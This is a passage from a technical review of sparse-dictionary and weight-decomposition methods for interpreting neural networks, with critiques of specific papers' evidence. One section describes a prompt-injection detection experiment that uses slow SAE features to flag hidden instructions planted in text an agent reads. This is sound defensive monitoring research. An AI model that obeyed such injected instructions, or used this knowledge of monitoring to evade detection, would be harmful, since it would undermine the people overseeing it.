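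The method's clearest success was on a small image classifier. At each layer it found one direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. The final layer's direction ranked a random animal-vehicle pair correctly with probability 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946. Setting the activation along this direction to the average for the image's correct group raised the network's accuracy at naming the exact class from 47.6% to 54.6%.

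On GPT-2 small, the benefit almost disappeared. The researchers could remove 80–95% of the interactions between features in either basis while keeping the increase in prediction loss below 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage. Its first four directions encoded a token's position in the text, as the leading PCA directions did, and most of its other directions were hard to interpret.

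Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from assuming there are no more features than dimensions. The three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why gradients would not help when there are more. PCA does not favor any axes for them, because the activation covariance is the same in every direction. If the next layer depends equally on all three, the gradient covariance is also the same in every direction. All the balanced values are then equal, and any pair of axes is as good as any other.

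In the discussion of a summary by Apollo Research, where the work originated, one reader suggested another possible explanation, that the gradients missed connections through saturated attention, where one score is so far ahead of the others that small changes have no effect. Someone replied that evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline gave similar results. The researchers also got similar results when they used gradients of the final layer instead of the next one. Superposition therefore seems the more likely explanation, though neither check tests it directly.

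### Sparse dictionaries trained on the output

If superposition is the obstacle, a natural response is to keep the sparse dictionary and change its loss, as an end-to-end SAE does. During training, the SAE's reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x in the running model. The loss keeps the sparsity penalty and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's new output probabilities differ from the original ones.

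For small errors, this loss is approximately

½ (x − x̂)ᵀ G (x − x̂)

where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The vector p holds the output probabilities, and J holds the gradients of the scores behind them with respect to x. This is the same kind of weighted error as in CoBRAS, except that G varies from one token to the next instead of being an average. In the two-variable system, where Q takes the place of G, an error of 1 in x₂ would cost 88 times as much as an error of 1 in x₁. An ordinary SAE would charge the same for both.

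Dan Braun and co-authors, some of whom also worked on the Local Interaction Basis, introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024. They reported that these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, and that the features were no harder to interpret. However, a reconstruction can lead to the right output through different computations in the later layers, so they tested a version that was also trained to reproduce those layers' activations.

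Gradient SAEs, which Jeffrey Olmo and co-authors proposed in the same year, make a smaller change to the TopK design. They choose the k active features by how strongly each would affect the model's loss as well as by size. In 2025 Adam Karvonen found that a short period of training on the output at the end brings comparable gains, so most of the training can use the ordinary loss. These gains are in how well the model works with the SAE in place, and they don't show whether the dictionary has found the model's own features.

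Some of the researchers who developed the Local Interaction Basis have since moved from decomposing activations to decomposing weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from 2025, writes a network's weights as a sum of components, trying to find ones of which only a few matter for any one input. It was first applied to small artificial networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that is easier to scale, followed later that year.

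### Limits of ranking by effect

A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 20 and 0. The first token gets almost all the attention, and the gradient of its share with respect to its score is about 0.000000002. But setting that score to zero would cut the share from nearly 1 to one half. Integrated gradients capture this larger change by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplying by the distance. The result here is about one half, but it depends on using zero as the baseline.

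Removing a direction avoids small-change approximations but can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. The snapshots of the travelling sine wave lie on a circle of radius 1. If we remove the first mode from the snapshot (0.71, 0.71), we get (0, 0.71), well inside the circle. A network trained only on points on the circle could react to this state in any way, so a large effect might occur because the state is unfamiliar rather than because we removed information. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tests but note that such methods are common and seem to work in practice.

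A direction that holds massive activations would probably rank near the top by effect on the output, even though it reveals very little about what a particular text means. Attention sinks depend on these few huge values, so removing the direction would probably disrupt the model on almost any text.

Importance also depends on which output we choose. If we observe x₂ instead of x₁ in the two-variable system, x₁ has no effect on the output, so its importance is zero. In a language model, the directions that matter for choosing between two names may differ from those that matter for predicting text in general. An analyst who wants to detect deception needs an output that changes when the model deceives, and that output may be as hard to define as the deception feature itself.

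The choice of texts matters for the same reason. Suppose the output has a gradient of 10 along one direction, but only in one text out of 10,000, and a gradient of 0.2 along another direction in every text. The mean squared gradients are 0.01 and 0.04, so the second direction ranks higher. A direction that becomes important only in rare and dangerous situations could therefore rank low by effect as well as by variance. Collecting examples of those situations would help, but only if someone already knows which situations to look for.

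A direction that matters to the output may still be hard to interpret. The balanced coordinate x₁ + 8.74x₂ is the best single number for predicting the output of the two-variable system, but it mixes two variables with different roles. In GPT-2 small, the texts that most strongly activate one direction of the Local Interaction Basis mostly contain "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and some contain surnames that begin with H. Neither pattern explains the texts that activate it moderately. Adding gradients to PCA didn't make its directions easier to interpret, so if the features of end-to-end SAEs are interpretable, sparsity is probably the reason.

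## Do dictionaries that read one token at a time miss what builds up over a text?

End-to-end SAEs measure reconstruction error differently, but like most SAEs they encode each token's activation separately. In November 2025, Lubana and colleagues argued that this fits language badly, because topics, speakers and unfinished sentences carry over from one token to the next.

### The independence argument

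In the Bayesian reading of the SAE objective, the reconstruction error corresponds to a likelihood and the sparsity penalty to a prior over codes. Turning the summed penalties back into a probability gives a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

Because the joint probability factors like this, the codes at different positions are independent. Every factor also has the same form, so the codes all follow the same distribution. Lubana and colleagues derive such a prior for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

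An independent prior doesn't make the fitted codes independent, though. Suppose each token's code z has an independent prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe x = z + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1. The best estimate of z is x/1.1, or about 91% of x, so the estimates are exactly as correlated from token to token as the observations. POD also ignores the order of its snapshots, but its coefficients for the cylinder wake still oscillate smoothly over time.

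Because the SAE treats each token independently, it can't use neighbouring tokens to resolve ambiguity. For example, when two features have similar directions, the previous token might help determine which one is active now.

The prior assumes that the number of active features doesn't depend on position. This matters most for a TopK SAE, because the other designs can use more features late in a text if that lowers the error.

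Lubana and colleagues also prove a result about switching between features. Suppose activations lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, and the SAE can use only K features at a time, with K smaller than m. If the reconstruction is accurate, some nearby activations must use different sets of features. Otherwise a single set of K features would cover the whole neighbourhood, and the reconstructions would lie in a flat K-dimensional region that can't match the surface. (The main statement also includes K = m, but activations along a straight line through the origin need only one feature and no switching.)

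This proof concerns geometry, as does the splitting of the travelling wave into still pictures, and it doesn't use token order. It becomes relevant to time only if context raises the surface's dimension above the number of active features in the SAE.

### Do activations change along a text?

To find out, Lubana and colleagues recorded activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. At each position they scaled the activations from many texts to unit length and averaged xxᵀ to get a matrix C. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C, the effective dimension is

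1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which equals k when the activations spread their energy evenly over k directions. It rises steadily with position. After the researchers shuffle the positions within each text, it stays nearly constant, as it should, because shuffling gives every position the same distribution.

They conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them. However, the effective dimension measures how activations vary across different texts at the same position. If each activation consisted of one feature picked at random from k orthogonal ones, the effective dimension would be k even though each activation contained only one feature.

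The calculation also does not subtract the average activation. Suppose half the squared length lies along a direction that all texts share, and the rest is spread evenly over 200 other directions. The effective dimension is then about 4. If the shared part drops to 30%, the effective dimension rises to about 11 without any new directions.

Autocorrelation gives more direct evidence of non-stationarity. The cosine similarity between tokens 5 to 20 positions apart changes along the text, whereas in a stationary signal it would depend only on the distance between them. Non-stationarity is also an obstacle to using SPOD.

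Lubana and colleagues project each activation onto the space spanned by the activations of earlier tokens, and find that 500 earlier tokens explain up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would be expected by chance, since Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and 500 random directions would explain 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance.

Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which raises the chance level further. If the variance along the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i, 500 vectors drawn independently from this distribution would explain about 70% of the variance of another vector drawn from it. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their result but quote only the 80%. The most informative baseline would use 500 activations from other documents, and only the difference between their result and that baseline would count as an effect of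 context.

### A control with shuffled documents

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper by Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik, uses a control of this kind. The paper joins sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the continuity between sentences. It then studies the features of standard SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

For a feature with direction d, let p = dᵀx be the amount of the activation along it. Persistence after τ tokens is

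R(τ) = (p̄_τ − p̄) / (p̄₀ − p̄)

where p̄ is the overall average of p, p̄₀ is its average where the feature is active, and p̄_τ is its average τ tokens later. A value of 1 means that the whole increase remains. In natural documents, persistence falls roughly as τ^(−0.32), and in shuffled ones roughly as τ^(−0.9). According to these fits, persistence after 512 tokens is 14% of its one-token value in natural documents but only 0.4% in shuffled ones.

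Persistence therefore depends on the document staying coherent. But an article about galaxies keeps mentioning galaxies, and each mention can activate the same feature again, so this dependence doesn't show that the network carries information forward from earlier tokens.

Luo and colleagues also test whether a token's SAE code misses something that earlier codes contain. They let each feature's earlier activation add some of that feature's direction to the current reconstruction. Using the code from one token earlier removes 0.6–0.9% of the remaining error on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma. Codes from shuffled documents give no improvement, so earlier codes do contain something useful, but very little that this simple method can use.

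### What a single activation already contains

The small improvement makes sense because, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, attention has already mixed earlier tokens into each activation. So a feature that reads only one activation can still respond to something from hundreds of tokens ago.

An experiment by Park and colleagues, which Lubana and colleagues repeat, gives good evidence that single activations can contain structure built up over hundreds of tokens. They place nine common words on a 3 × 3 grid and write out a random walk of 500 tokens between neighbouring words. The model never saw this grid in training, but after enough steps it predicts words that are neighbours on the grid. Ordinary PCA of its activations then shows the grid. PCA ignores token order, as a standard SAE does, so the grid structure must already be present in single activations.

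Standard SAE codes show the grid only partly. The question is therefore how well an SAE represents the information from earlier in the text that its input already contains.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose to split each activation into a part that its context can supply and a part that is new. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), has four steps:

1. Encode the current activation and all earlier ones with a linear map followed by ReLU.
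2. Use a single attention layer to compare the current encoding with the earlier ones, and take a weighted average of the earlier ones. This gives the predictable code p_t.
3. Subtract its reconstruction, Dp_t, from the activation x_t.
4. Encode the remainder with a TopK or BatchTopK SAE to get the novel code n_t.

Training minimises

‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λR(n_t)

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so only the novel code has an independent prior. The predictable code can use any number of features and can be correlated over time.

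The word "predictable" is slightly misleading, because step 2 uses the current activation to decide which earlier ones to average. If an activation exactly repeats one from 300 tokens ago, the attention layer can find the match and reproduce it, even if nothing in the earlier text suggested that it would recur. DMD, by contrast, has to forecast the next state without using that state as input.

On web text, TFA explains 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part accounts for about 80% of the reconstruction's length. Lubana and colleagues regard this as in line with the 80% from the projection test, but that test measured variance, and the predictable part alone explains 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. Unlike variance, length includes the average activation, so much of the predictable part is probably close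 to constant.

The two codes do separate slow from fast changes. The researchers use a Fourier transform to split the activations for each story into slow and fast halves with equal energy. They then measure how closely each code agrees with each half about which tokens are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
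| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes of tokens from the same event are much more similar than those of tokens from different events. This pattern is much weaker in standard SAEs, and clustering their codes tends to group identical words instead.

A third test uses sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Lubana and colleagues compare the average codes of the subject, verb and object in 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions. The similarities between predictable codes are nearly the same in both sets, while those between SAE codes differ a lot. Lubana and colleagues interpret the stable similarities as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct reading. But a weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly in any sentence, so it could give the same result without distinguishing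 the two readings.

The grid provides stronger evidence because it includes an intervention. The researchers replace the last word's code with that of another word on the grid and check whether the model now predicts the new word's neighbours. This works for four of the nine words with the predictable code, for two of those four with the novel code, and for essentially none with standard SAEs.

TFA also has practical drawbacks. On Llama, the novel part sometimes dominated during training until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper Llama layer, the predictable part never became dominant. The researchers suggest that standard SAEs may suit deep layers better, because layers near the output may discard context that is no longer useful.

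### Temporal SAEs

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, a different paper from the one on curved features, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary encoder but change the training. They assume that a text's high-level properties, such as its topic, stay nearly the same from token to token, while low-level ones, such as grammar, change quickly.

They assign 20% of the dictionary to a high-level group before training. This group has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, and the full dictionary then reconstructs it again. For each token i in a batch of N, they also take the token just before it in the same text and add a contrastive loss:

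−log [ e^(s_ii) / (e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_iN)) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the high-level code of token i and that of the token before token j. The loss falls when neighbours in the same text have similar codes and tokens from different texts have different ones. A matching term makes the same comparison in the other direction. A code that never changed would not reduce the loss, because all similarities would be 1 and the loss would be log N, the same as if the code could not tell texts apart.

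On Gemma-2-2B, a Temporal SAE explains 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Bhalla and colleagues score smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower is smoother. The Temporal SAE's high-level group of features scores 0.10 and its low-level group 0.15. Its full dictionary scores 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The loss therefore seems to sort smooth features into one group without making the dictionary smoother overall.

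The high-level codes are better than those of standard SAEs for identifying the subject of an exam question and for telling which question a token came from. The loss already rewards codes that tell texts apart, which is close to telling which question a token came from. Identifying the subject is a better test, because training uses no subject labels and different questions can share a subject.

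There is also some evidence that Temporal SAEs are useful in practice. In a steering test with 30 concepts, their features changed the content of the model's writing while keeping it more coherent than other SAE features did, though the concepts were not perfectly matched between dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues also used the features to examine a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. Features for quotations and formal language were more active in the rejected answers, which led the researchers to notice that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for the chosen ones. Another paper, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses the method to track reasoning features during reinforcement learning.

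A Temporal SAE uses token order only in training. Once trained, it reads one activation at a time, like a standard SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues join unrelated passages, some features stay active after the subject changes. The encoder keeps nothing from earlier tokens, so the signal that keeps these features active must be in the current activation.

### A decay rate for each feature

Luo and colleagues object that both methods decide in advance which part of the code should carry context. Their Persistent SAE gives every feature a memory and learns how quickly it fades. At each token, a BatchTopK encoder produces a sparse code a, which updates a running state h:

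h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h. The coefficient λ_j lies between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it together with the encoder and decoder. With λ_j near 0, the feature depends almost entirely on the current token. With λ_j = 0.9, the feature keeps 90% of its previous state at each step. Training favors keeping earlier state only when doing so improves the reconstruction.

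Learned coefficients vary widely between features. In Pythia-160M, the median is 0.125 and the 95th percentile is 0.445. The distribution hardly changes with the starting values. Larger models tend to have higher coefficients, with a median of 0.338 and a 95th percentile of 0.622 in Pythia-12B. When all the features in Pythia-160M have to share one coefficient, it settles at about 0.04.

These timescales are short. A state halves in ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens, which is less than one token at λ = 0.445 and about 1.5 at λ = 0.622. Among the example slow Gemma features from Luo and colleagues, the highest coefficient is 0.918, a half-life of eight tokens. In the earlier test, standard SAE features stayed detectable for hundreds of tokens, so most of that persistence must come from the activations themselves, and the SAE gains little from storing it separately.

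This also affects how we interpret the paper's test on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads, such as an email. Luo and colleagues have Gemma-2-2B read records of another model's work. They train a classifier to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text, then apply it up to 350 tokens later. They use only failed attacks, so that the classifier can't rely on the agent's harmful actions. The accuracy of standard SAEs falls towards chance, while the slowest 1% of Persistent SAE features keep a clearer signal.

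With λ = 0.918, only 1.4% of an activation's contribution would remain after 50 tokens. Unless some slow features have much higher coefficients, the later signal has to come from new activations of the same features. Luo and colleagues expect both earlier and new activations to contribute. The classifier was never retrained at later positions, so the result shows that the slow features keep their meaning, but it doesn't show that standard SAEs lose the information, which could have moved to other features.

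At every distance tested, adding a direction built from slow features also made Gemma more likely to answer that an injection had occurred. This is evidence that the direction affects the monitoring model's answers, but it doesn't show what affected the original agent.

### Comparing the methods

Luo and colleagues trained all the methods on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features and about 500 million tokens:

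| Method | Active features the decoder reads | Variance explained | With only the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 20 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Temporal SAE | 20 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Persistent SAE | 560 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| TFA | 3,678 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

These scores are hard to compare because the decoders read very different numbers of active features. Keeping only the 20 largest features makes the numbers equal, but it removes most of the predictable code, which TFA relies on and which was not trained to be sparse. Luo and colleagues therefore leave TFA out of their main comparison.

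TFA may also have scored lower here partly because it needs more data or different settings. Its attention layer adds about a billion parameters at this dictionary size, while a Persistent SAE adds only one per feature. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA matched standard SAEs when trained on a billion tokens, twice as many as here.

None of these scores measures how well a method represents context. An SAE can reconstruct every activation accurately and still spread a topic over hundreds of features.

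### Missing, scattered or without a rule

The criticism of standard SAEs could mean that they lose information about the past. Luo and colleagues test this by joining exam questions on different subjects and training a linear classifier to identify the current subject at each token. They measure its performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Features from Gemma-2-2B | 1% of features | All features |
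|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| The same SAE, averaged over time with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When all its features are used, the standard SAE tracks the subject nearly as well as the Persistent SAE, so its codes still contain most of the information about the subject. A running average of those codes does better than either SAE. Averaging makes the reconstruction much worse, but tracking the subject doesn't require a reconstruction.

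The results fit better with the claim that the information is scattered. A random 1% of the standard SAE's features are almost useless for identifying the subject, while the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features do nearly as well as its full set. That helps anyone who has to inspect features by hand. But the comparison with random features favors the Persistent SAE, because rarely active features can't reveal much. A comparison between the slow features and others that are active equally often would be useful.

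Topics remain spread over groups of features even in a Persistent SAE. Luo and colleagues find groups of features that tend to be active within 16 tokens of each other, such as several related to sport or several related to clinical studies. When two documents on the same subject appear in a row, the other features in a feature's group respond more strongly to the continued subject than the feature itself does.

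By design, a standard SAE also has no rule for how its code changes between tokens, and the alternatives only partly supply one. A Temporal SAE encourages neighbouring codes to be similar without specifying how one leads to the next. Without new input, each feature in a Persistent SAE fades at its own rate, so the rule is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries between 0 and 1. This rule can't represent one feature giving way to another, or the rotating coefficients of the travelling wave. TFA has a more flexible rule, but it uses the activation it is supposed to explain.

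A stricter test would predict the next activation from earlier codes alone and compare the error with that of copying the latest activation. Even a good forecast would describe how states tend to follow each other, not a step that the network carries out, as is also true of DMD along a text.

### Is a smooth feature a meaningful one?

Smoothness is weak evidence on its own because all three methods encourage it. If we feed independent random numbers into a Persistent SAE's running state with λ = 0.9, neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.9 even though the input has no structure.

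Luo and colleagues measure how much of their features' smoothness comes from the running average. On Gemma, the slow features' states score 0.03, where lower is smoother, compared with 0.14 for BatchTopK, an ordinary SAE. But the sparse codes that feed those states score 0.26, so they are less smooth than BatchTopK's. Luo and colleagues also report that features with higher learned coefficients persist longer in the original activations. This is better evidence, because the running average doesn't affect those activations.

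Smoothness doesn't determine what a feature represents either. In one variant of the Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, instead of its immediate neighbour. The high-level features remained just as smooth, but accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 0.11, accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10, and accuracy on subjects hardly changed.

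A feature that tracks position in the text would be very smooth but would carry no information about the content. A useful feature for a word such as "not" should change abruptly, because the word can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a single token. In the prompt-injection test, fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text, and the slow features became more useful only later.

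## Do dictionaries fitted at one layer miss the computation between layers?

Temporal and Persistent SAEs use neighbouring tokens, but all their data come from one layer. Replacing every weight after layer 10 of a transformer with random numbers would make the model produce nonsense, but the activations at layer 10 would stay the same, and so would an SAE fitted to them. The SAE's training data contain nothing about the map from those activations to the next layer's.

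Fitting a second SAE at layer 11 adds a list of features after the step to the one before it, but doesn't give the connections between the two lists.

### Predicting a feature set's next values

We can test how well an SAE's features predict their own values at the next layer by fitting the best linear prediction from their current values and the input from attention. The relative error of this prediction is called the invariance residual. It is 0 for a closed set of features and 1 for a prediction that is always zero. Dhor and Chen also used it to compare pooled and per-layer maps.

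Dhor and Chen compare sets of 32 functions halfway through three models. The spectral set combines leading principal directions with random nonlinear functions. For the SAE set, they take the 32 most frequently active features from public SAEs with roughly 16,000 to 65,000 features.

| Model | Spectral set | Random directions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
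| Gemma-2-2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

The squared residual is the share of the total squared value that the fit misses. For GPT-2 small, the fit misses about 40% with the SAE features and 9% with the spectral set.

The SAE features do worse than random directions in all three models. Dhor and Chen tentatively suggest that sparsity works against closure, because it confines each feature to a few inputs, while a closed set has to account for wherever the next layer moves those inputs.

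However, the result depends on how they choose the 32 features:

| Rule for choosing SAE features | SAE residual divided by spectral residual |
|---|---|
| Active most often | 2.05 |
| Random choice among features in use | 1.70 |
| Largest average activation | 1.36 |
| Largest variance | 0.70 |
| Most variance explained as a set | 0.63 |

With either of the last two rules, the SAE features beat the spectral set in every case. Dhor and Chen had preregistered a criterion for success, which required the SAE residual to be clearly the highest and the spectral residual clearly the lowest in at least 80% of combinations. This ordering held in only 49% of the 75 combinations tested. Choosing features by variance probably gives a set close to principal directions, which the spectral set also contains.

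The test can't show that a whole SAE is far from closure, because it uses 32 features out of tens of thousands, and the next value of one feature may depend on any of the others.

The result for GPT-2 small also depends on whitening, which Dhor and Chen apply to every set. Without it, the SAE features have the lowest residual (0.287, against 0.301 for the spectral set and 0.341 for random directions). Dhor and Chen attribute this to sparsity, since the chosen features are zero about 91% of the time and a target that is mostly zero is easy to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because always predicting zero gives a residual of 1. Perhaps a few features with large, steady values dominate the unwhitened score. Whitening changes how far an imperfect set appears to be from closure, though it can't change whether a set is perfectly closed.

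At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the SAE's sparse codes have a residual of 0.648. Its decoder directions, without the encoder's nonlinearity, have a residual of 0.375, close to the 0.354 for random directions. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the encoder rather than the directions. The encoder sets many features to exactly zero, and a linear fit is bad at predicting when a feature will switch on.

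### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same form and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its training objective includes the computation between them. It is in effect a much wider feed-forward block in which few hidden units are active at once. Since it replaces the block's nonlinearity, we can calculate how strongly one feature directly affects a later one at the same token. Ignoring normalisation, this is the inner product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction.

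*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If a model adds to the same direction in ten successive blocks, a cross-layer transcoder may need only one feature to describe this, where ordinary transcoders need ten.

Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model has 10 million features. When it replaces all the feed-forward blocks, the most likely next token matches the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The match rate is this low partly because they excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident, and partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

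To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at every layer as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their original values. Apart from the features' own thresholds, everything is now linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

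An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. For example, when the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" that already starts with N, it writes "DAG". The graph contains three main paths, one from each of the last three words, which lead through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

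The error terms guarantee that the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change the activations along a feature's direction and check the effects on later features and on the output. The effects generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

Each graph applies to one prompt, much as a linearised flow model applies only near the flow it was linearised around. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the weights between features directly, which would cover all prompts. Interference often made these weights harder to understand, but the researchers could still use them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

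Freezing attention leaves out part of the computation too. The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of these patterns to the graphs. An attention head scores a pair of tokens with vectors r and s as rᵀΩs, where the matrix Ω comes from the head's weights. If r is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and s is a sum of the same features with strengths bⱼ, the score is

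Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀΩfⱼ)

so each pair of features makes its own contribution.

The matrix Ω can also supply a basis without any dictionary. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, train a small model that stores 100 features in 50 dimensions and has an attention head that should respond to 20 particular pairs of features. After training, the singular vectors of Ω line up with all 40 features in those pairs. These features have also become nearly orthogonal to each other.

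This basis comes from the map rather than the states. But singular vectors are always orthogonal, so they can't match features that overlap, and a head has only as many useful pairs as it has dimensions. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect because nobody knows those models' true features. Franco and colleagues instead confirm their theory's prediction that a few singular vectors should be enough to explain where a head attends.

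### Several layers at once

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder can encode the activations of several layers into one sparse code and reconstruct all those layers from it, which is a sparse counterpart to stacking a token's states across depth and running PCA. A single feature can then represent a concept that stays in the residual stream for many layers, but the code contains no rule for computing one layer from the previous one.

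Standard crosscoders may not find many features that span several layers. *fmxcoders* reports that these crosscoders spread their output weights evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers drive each feature's activation.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep separate dictionaries and make the connections between them sparse. They train one SAE on the input x of a feed-forward block and another on its output y, using the loss

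‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is the number of active features in each SAE. The Jacobian entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in output feature i per unit of a very small change in input feature j. Penalising these entries favours dictionaries in which each output feature depends on few input features. The Local Interaction Basis had a similar aim but allowed no more features than dimensions.

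With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active in each SAE, so at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. In a small test model, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

The Jacobian became much sparser, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the features were about as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. The method also made the Jacobian much sparser in a trained model than in one with random weights. This control is valuable because Heap and co-authors found that SAE features from random transformers can look about as interpretable as those from trained ones. So far the method covers only single feed-forward blocks, not attention or a whole network.

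### Decomposing the weights

A network's weights define its map, so another option is to decompose them directly. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how much of the input lies along v and adds that amount of u to the output. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but its vectors must be orthogonal. The subcomponents' vectors don't have to be, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

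Many different sums give the same W. The method looks for one in which each input needs only a few subcomponents:

1. For each input, an auxiliary network estimates every subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1.
3. The loss compares the resulting output with the original model's output and adds a penalty for high values of g.

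A subcomponent with g = 0 must therefore be removable, fully or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones. Suppose a decomposition writes a weight of 1 as 1 + 5 − 5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so a method that always removed both would count them as unimportant. Removing only one changes the weight to −4 or 6, and random removal will eventually detect this.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in several small artificial networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except its embeddings. It also added a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, because random sampling can easily miss it.

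They use a deliberately bad decomposition to explain why this strictness matters. It has one component for each training text, chosen to produce the correct output for that text on its own. Each text then needs only one component, but the components form a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. This decomposition fails when the components for other texts are partly left in place.

The language model's decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition is also only partly robust to a search for damaging removals. The divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues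 think some of this divergence is unavoidable, because a thorough search can exploit faint interference between thousands of nearly inactive subcomponents.

The decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But it trains on the model's output, while transcoders normally train on each block's activations. When the objectives were matched, the decomposition was no longer consistently better, although its results depended less on the training objective.

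The same method also works on attention, which is an advantage over ordinary transcoders. Many subcomponents span several attention heads. For example, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces this by looking only for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of texts.

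### Flow models need modes and equations

A Galerkin model of a flow needs modes and equations for their coefficients. With 50 modes, each equation has 1,275 quadratic terms, one for each different product aⱼaₖ, so the whole model has 63,750. An SAE fitted at one layer provides something like the modes, but not the equations.

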